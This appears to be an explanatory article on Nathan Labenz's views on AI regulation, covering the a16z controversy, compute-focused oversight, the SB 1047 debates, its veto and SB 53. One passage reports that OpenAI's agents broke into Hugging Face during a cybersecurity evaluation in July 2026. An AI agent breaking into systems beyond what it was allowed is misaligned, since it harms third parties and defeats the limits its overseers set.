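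Labenz passed over the critics' reasons. One chief executive quoted by PYMNTS wrote, "Thanks, very helpful list to not accept money from," but other critics were more specific. Founders who pulled out of meetings said that such statements endangered open-source research and helped large companies shape regulation in their favour. Some doubted that investors were competent to audit a model, and thought that the text mostly protected investors from risk. Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab*, a newsletter item from the time, played down the social media drama and complained of vague definitions and a limiting approach to testing. Press Herald reported that many in Silicon Valley saw support for AI laws from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as an attempt to keep newer companies from competing with them.

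Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objected to the fourth commitment. He wrote that it is "literally impossible" to ensure that a general-purpose model is safe, and that trying to do so would probably reduce safety. Labenz and Howard both start from the fact that a general system has no fixed list of uses. Labenz concludes that the most capable models need special caution, while Howard concludes that nobody can certify the model itself.

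a16z later took a related view in its policy work. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, the firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, argued for regulating harmful uses of AI instead of its development. That approach suits a fraud or a bad medical product, where someone has chosen to use AI in a particular way. It offers less protection if a model could cause harm during training or testing, before anyone has put it to use.

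Taneja replied the day after the launch. He praised open source, promised that the government would hear from founders at every stage as well as from rich companies, and distinguished a company's internal governance from regulation. Speaking for Taneja's firm, General Catalyst, Bhargava later warned the House Energy and Commerce Committee that having no guardrails could harm society and erode public trust, but opposed premature regulation and preferred one national framework to a patchwork of state laws.

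Labenz stayed on speaking terms with a16z. Chowdhry (2025) reported in *a16z Acquires Turpentine And Names Erik Torenberg As Partner* that the firm had bought Turpentine, the podcast network of Labenz's co-host Erik Torenberg, in April 2025 and made Torenberg a partner. The network carried Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, so it now belonged to a company he had criticised. Labenz later interviewed Perault, and Torenberg interviewed Labenz on a16z's show. These friendly exchanges fit Wiblin's observation that people behave better in conversation than on Twitter.

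### The backfire argument

Labenz thought the response to Taneja was rude and also bad strategy. He thought accelerationists who wanted to avoid heavy regulation should have cited the commitments as proof that the industry could regulate itself. Attacking the commitments risked bringing that regulation about.

Labenz had no figures to hand, but he had the impression that clear majorities of the public were worried about AI, much as clear majorities in the United States favoured legalising cannabis. Pew Research Center surveys support him, having found that far more Americans feel mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited.

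The government had the power to act and a motive to do so early, because many in Washington believed they had left social media alone for too long. Labenz found it odd that a16z courted the Defense Department as a customer for military technology while showing contempt for people who cooperated with the government on AI. He imagined a self-driving car company responding to a fatal accident by telling the public to "just suck it up". No company that needed its customers' trust would do that. He expected officials who heard the equivalent from AI investors to decide that they could not trust the industry, and to impose harsher or badly designed rules as a result.

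The last step is the weakest, because an industry with money, organisation and sometimes good arguments may get what it wants even from officials who distrust it. Labenz also allowed that the rhetoric might attract ambitious founders to a16z even if it annoyed senators. In December 2023 a16z also announced that it would donate to members of Congress who shared its views on technology. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) quoted a16z's co-founder Ben Horowitz as writing, "We are non-partisan, one-issue voters."

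The following year's events counted against Labenz's prediction. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, described a "winning crusade" against SB 1047 in which Casado, a partner at a16z, had been a particularly forceful voice. In this case, at least, forceful opposition had not brought harsher rules. The result does not prove that belligerence helped, because many others opposed the bill, some with detailed objections. Casado said afterwards that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation.

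The government did tighten control in 2026. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of a new model at the government's request. Together these measures work much like a licensing system.

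Accelerationist rhetoric is a poor explanation for these measures. They apply to the most capable models, which suggests that the government was responding to what the models could do. Anthropic, the company that had to withdraw its models, would also have been an unlikely first target for officials who wanted to punish contempt, since Labenz had called it "probably the leader in thoughtful policy engagement" in 2023.

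Wiblin thought the most likely cause of harsh regulation was a disaster, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down essential systems or a pandemic created with AI's help. Public opinion could then "turn on a dime", even if nobody in particular was to blame. He therefore thought people whose greatest fear was government overreach should support "keyhole solutions", meaning the smallest rules that would prevent such a disaster. On this reasoning, accelerationists who defeat a modest rule that would have prevented a catastrophe may face a much harsher one afterward.

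Wiblin said he had mixed feelings about this. Part of him thought that if Andreessen wanted to go to the Senate and insult the senators, people who disagreed with him should let him. But he also saw that angry legislators might pass rules that burdened developers without making anyone safer.

No disaster on the scale Wiblin described has happened yet, so his prediction remains untested. In a smaller incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The break-in came after the June measures, so it cannot have caused them. In November, California sued OpenAI over it.

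## Who should restrain AI developers, and Labenz's positions on SB 1047

Wiblin wanted the least regulation that would prevent a disaster, which leaves open who should be regulated. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Labenz argued that governments should concentrate on the large clusters of chips used to train frontier models, which he thought were the only place where they could realistically control AI. In 2023, a developer needed tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips to train a frontier model, at roughly $30,000 each. Each chip draws 700 watts, so a large cluster uses as much electricity as a small town and is hard to hide.

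Labenz did not want to burden ordinary developers. Anyone could adapt Meta's free model, Llama 2, on one desktop machine, and he thought AI was already too useful for people to give up. He expected them to carry on in secret if the government tried to stop them, and perhaps to pool their home computers to train a powerful model. Copies from every stage of training would then circulate, including some with no safeguards. Labenz had once suggested that OpenAI delete GPT-4-early, and the company thanked him without saying whether it would. He also thought society could not cope for long if everyone had unrestricted access to ever stronger models. Monitoring large computing clusters therefore helps only while training a dangerous model requires one.

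Labenz gave Canada as his example of bad regulation. Anthropic had not reached an agreement with the regulator there, so it did not offer its model Claude 2, and a Canadian historian he interviewed had to use Llama 2 on his own computer instead. Labenz did want a rule that AIs must identify themselves as AIs, an idea he took from the writer Yuval Noah Harari. He hoped a social norm would be enough, with a law as the fallback.

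He thought existing product liability law was "probably enough" for harm that AI products cause, and that developers should answer for what their AIs do, as other manufacturers do for their products. He doubted that courts would let AI developers claim protection under Section 230, the US law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. He had heard of a suicide in Europe after conversations with a chatbot, and presumed that the developer could be liable in such a case. He still expected the federal government to do more.

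### Company staff and government users

Labenz also trusted the leading companies to help write the rules. Altman had asked for supervision of the most capable models but not of research or small developers, and Labenz called this "a pretty good job". He did not want senators to work out a policy by themselves and thought someone had to bring them a sensible proposal.

Labenz closed by telling the staff of those companies that they had the power to change a company's course. OpenAI's employees had just used that power to bring Altman back by threatening to leave. He warned that "I was just doing my job" does not age well as an excuse, and asked them to keep questioning even the goal of building artificial general intelligence, which he thought nobody outside the companies was in a position to do. The Altman episode is limited evidence for this power because nearly all the staff wanted the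 same thing, whereas employees who want their company to slow down may be in a minority.

Labenz called the government "easily the most problematic user of AI" because it has a monopoly on force. He would not have banned police face recognition, but he wanted officers to do some checking before they made an arrest, such as whether the suspect could have been at the scene. He suggested that regulators try out their rules on government first.

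Labenz admitted that he had mostly avoided the subject of weapons because it upset him. He worried that an arms race creates pressure to remove the human who approves each strike, because that person is the slowest part of an automated weapon. He said he would probably rather risk China breaking an agreement than guarantee that both China and the United States ended up with such weapons. He thought the Defense Department had started from decent principles, since it was not rushing to take people out of important decisions.

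### The May 2024 debate and Labenz's alternative bill

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, addressed catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Labenz discussed it in May 2024 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*. He spoke with Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill; Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at the Mercatus Center, a think tank; and Steve Newman, an entrepreneur who had helped create what became Google Docs.

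At that stage the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and others likely to be as capable. A developer had to give reasonable assurance that its model would not enable harms such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The bill also created a Frontier Model Division inside the state government.

Labenz had read the bill closely and thought it neither a power grab nor a plot to protect big companies. But he had long considered himself a libertarian, and he shared Ball's fear that a new agency might use the bill's ambiguities to expand its power. Ball pointed out that fees and fines from AI companies would fund the Division, much as the nuclear industry funds the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That could make it too close to the companies, and legislators could not easily shrink it by cutting its budget. Calvin answered that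 the Division could not license models or write binding rules, and that the attorney general would do most of the enforcement in court. Ball replied that the Division could still change the computing threshold.

Labenz then sketched an alternative he called "SB 1048". The law would list a few abilities that no AI may have and forbid anyone to distribute a model that has them, whether as a download or an online service. Before release, independent testers would try to draw out the forbidden abilities. They would not need the company's trade secrets or the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If a motivated crowd of testers failed to find an ability, that would be decent evidence, though not proof, that the model lacked it.

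Calvin liked outside testing but doubted that a statute could define the forbidden abilities. His group had tried to define "deceptive" and "self-replicating" systems and found it easier to describe the disasters the law should prevent. He also expected companies to hire a firm like Deloitte to work through a checklist, and then to consider their responsibility met.

Ball said he would most prefer a legal ban on specified abilities, but that nobody yet had the science to apply one. A law might forbid a biology model that can design dangerous bacteria, but someone would have to decide which bacteria are dangerous and in what circumstances. Developers also could not remove one ability from a model without damaging others. He wanted research into testing first, and legal protection for independent researchers whose work broke companies' terms of use.

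These are strong objections to a ban, but weaker objections to the testing half of Labenz's idea, because a legislature can require access for testers without deciding in advance what they must find. Labenz also wanted testers to be free to tell the public what they had seen a model do, a proposal that came directly from his removal from OpenAI's red team.

The final bill protected employees who reported serious risks, and its definition of an employee included unpaid advisers who help assess those risks. A volunteer in Labenz's position would probably have qualified. But the protection applied to reports to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, so it would not have covered his conversations with friends in safety research.

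### What changed by August

Between May and August, Labenz drew back from his tentative support because some revisions seemed to give a Frontier Model Board too much power. He thought a misguided board "could easily have done more harm than good". He did not say which revisions he meant, but a California State Assembly committee analysis describes some that he may have had in mind. They placed the Division under a Board of Frontier Models and removed an exemption from some of the bill's duties.

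By late August, when Labenz recorded The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, he had changed his mind again: "If I were the governor, I would sign the bill." He thought the bill was less ambitious than the May version and probably better.

The most important amendment replaced the standard of reasonable assurance, which required a developer to be able to vouch for its model, with one of reasonable care. Under reasonable care, a court would ask whether the developer had taken sensible precautions against unreasonable risks, as negligence law already requires of companies in general. Developers also had to publish their safety plans, though they could redact trade secrets and material that might endanger the public. Labenz agreed with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that SB 1047 had become mainly a transparency bill.

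The Legislature also limited the bill to expensive models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became legally responsible for the result if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

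Suppose that $1 million buys 10²⁴ operations:

| Project | Operations | Cost | Who must take reasonable care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a new model | 2 × 10²⁶ | $200 million | The company |
| A start-up fine-tunes it lightly | 10²² | $10,000 | Still the company |
| A start-up fine-tunes it heavily | 2 × 10²⁵ | $20 million | Still the company |
| A start-up fine-tunes it very heavily | 4 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | The start-up, for its version |

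In the third row, the start-up spends twice the $10 million but stays below the computing threshold, so the original developer stays responsible. The bill's wording on light fine-tuning is clumsy, and a literal reader could argue that it leaves out the second row. Labenz, Calvin and Ball all took it to mean that the original developer remained responsible. If computing prices fell by 60%, the company's model would cost $80 million and the bill would not cover it.

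In May, Labenz had suggested a limit on how long the original developer should be responsible for other people's changes. He now thought $10 million was too high, because people typically spend a few dollars or a few hundred fine-tuning a model. The threshold seemed to him unfair to Meta, which lets anyone download and modify its models, and too lenient on companies that build products on them. He particularly wanted sellers of AI agents that act in the real world to share the responsibility.

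Labenz mistakenly described the board as "now entirely removed", a change that mattered to him. The Legislature had removed only the Frontier Model Division, as Calvin and Ball both said in the same episode. The final bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have to approve the Government Operations Agency's annual updates to the computing thresholds, its binding rules for auditors and its safety guidance before they took effect.

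The remaining board was weaker than the regulator Labenz had feared. It could not bring small projects under the law, because the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation. Developers had to consider its safety guidance, but the guidance was not binding. Ball still thought the agency was a poor choice, since it mainly provides services such as IT and personnel to the rest of the state government. Labenz endorsed the bill believing that his main objection had disappeared, though he might have supported it anyway.

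### If companies are already liable

In 2023 Labenz thought liability law was probably enough. The amended bill used the standard of care already in negligence law, so it is reasonable to ask why he wanted it. Ball had asked in May what the bill's "marginal utility" was, since the victims of an AI catastrophe could already sue "1000 different ways".

Labenz's main answer was disclosure. Companies were building systems with unprecedented abilities, and he thought making them publish their safety plans was "simply a prudent step". A lawsuit usually comes after the damage, and no company could properly compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed many people. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general go to court over an imminent threat to public safety, before anyone was hurt. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and pay for an independent audit every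 year from 2026. The penalty for a serious violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $200 million model in the table, the maximum first penalty would be $20 million.

The bill therefore added quite a lot to existing law. Labenz's two positions are compatible if liability deals with ordinary harms and disclosure with catastrophic ones, but he never made that distinction himself. In 2023 he said only that liability might be enough and that he expected more from the federal government anyway.

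Ball agreed in August that the bill had improved greatly, but he still opposed it. He disputed the claim that it merely restated existing law, because courts have rarely held software makers responsible for negligence. Cyberattacks do billions of dollars of damage, and software companies do not pay for it. Ball thought this freedom from liability was part of why software had been so successful, and that SB 1047 would end it for large AI models. He imagined an ambitious prosecutor suing over a cyberattack in which someone had used GPT-4. Even if nobody knew exactly what the model had contributed, one judge's poor decision could set the standard for the whole country.

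He also objected to California making rules that would in practice apply everywhere, and expected states like Texas to resent it. He argued that regulating models instead of their uses was such a break with the past that it needed strong evidence of dramatic progress within five to ten years, and he had not seen that evidence.

Calvin accepted that negligence cases against software companies had seldom succeeded but thought a catastrophe would change that. Suing drug makers over the misuse of their products had also seemed difficult before the opioid cases against Purdue Pharma. A software licence can limit claims by the customer who accepts it, but not claims by a bank that hackers use the software to attack, because the bank never agreed to the licence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that August, he said the bill was partly meant to remind companies of a duty they already had. A statute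 would make it harder to persuade executives that the duty did not apply to them.

Calvin argued that the bill made sense even for someone unsure how dangerous AI would become. If the risks turned out to be imaginary, there would be no harm for developers to be liable for. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that the bill would still cost something, which Calvin estimated at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training. Like Wiblin, Calvin thought that waiting for a disaster would lead to worse laws. Ball conceded that this was the major risk of his own approach.

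Calvin had the better argument on disclosure, which takes little effort and is useful whether or not AI progress slows down. Ball's point about the courts is harder to answer because "reasonable care" had no settled meaning for frontier models. The bill listed factors for judges to consider, such as how a developer's safety plan compared with those of its competitors, but did not specify how much care was enough.

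### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter that called for federal rules instead, to give developers clarity and certainty. Labenz said the letter "really does not move me at all". He thought a company that had caused so much confusion over the previous year was in no position to ask for clarity, and cited its recent use of strawberry emojis to hint at a coming product. He was still enthusiastic about OpenAI's products.

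This was a sharp change from November 2023, when he had praised OpenAI's policy work alongside Anthropic's. The earlier praise was for general proposals, when OpenAI faced no bill like SB 1047. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Calvin said that AI companies in general find it easy to support regulation in the abstract. He thought they often want a law that makes the rest of the industry do what they already do and lets them certify their own compliance.

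Labenz's complaint about OpenAI's credibility does not rebut the argument for federal rules. Ball read the letter as mainly a dispute over whether California was the right body to regulate AI. A company could think California was the wrong regulator and still sincerely want supervision of frontier models. Calvin replied to the argument for federal rules by saying that Congress could override the state at any time, but that waiting for it to act was not a credible plan.

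Labenz still thought well of Anthropic. It had asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote in a letter that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Labenz called the letter "solid plain spoken analysis". The letter was not a full endorsement, as Anthropic still found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous to us", according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

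### The veto and SB 53

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, as Ball had predicted. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was being used for something risky. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and did not rule out a state law.

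Newsom's first objection also applies to Labenz's view that governments should concentrate on the largest clusters. Calvin had already given the best defence of that approach when he argued that if someone can build a dangerous model for $10,000, no California liability law will stop it from spreading. A size threshold misses some dangerous models but covers the ones a state law can affect.

The second objection is weaker. The bill's duties concerned mass casualties and comparable disasters and did not require a separate safety case for every trivial use. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly consisted of having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

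Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it assessments of the risks from models they use internally. The requirement to send assessments addresses Labenz's worry, raised in May 2024, that the public learns about a model only when its developer is ready to show it.

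SB 53 omits SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its Board of Frontier Models. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators also dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The law still applies only to models above a computing threshold, so in 2025 Newsom accepted much of the focus on size that he had criticised a year earlier.

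SB 53 is close to the transparency bill that Labenz thought he was endorsing in August 2024. However, he is not known to have commented publicly on SB 53 or on whether Congress should override state AI laws.
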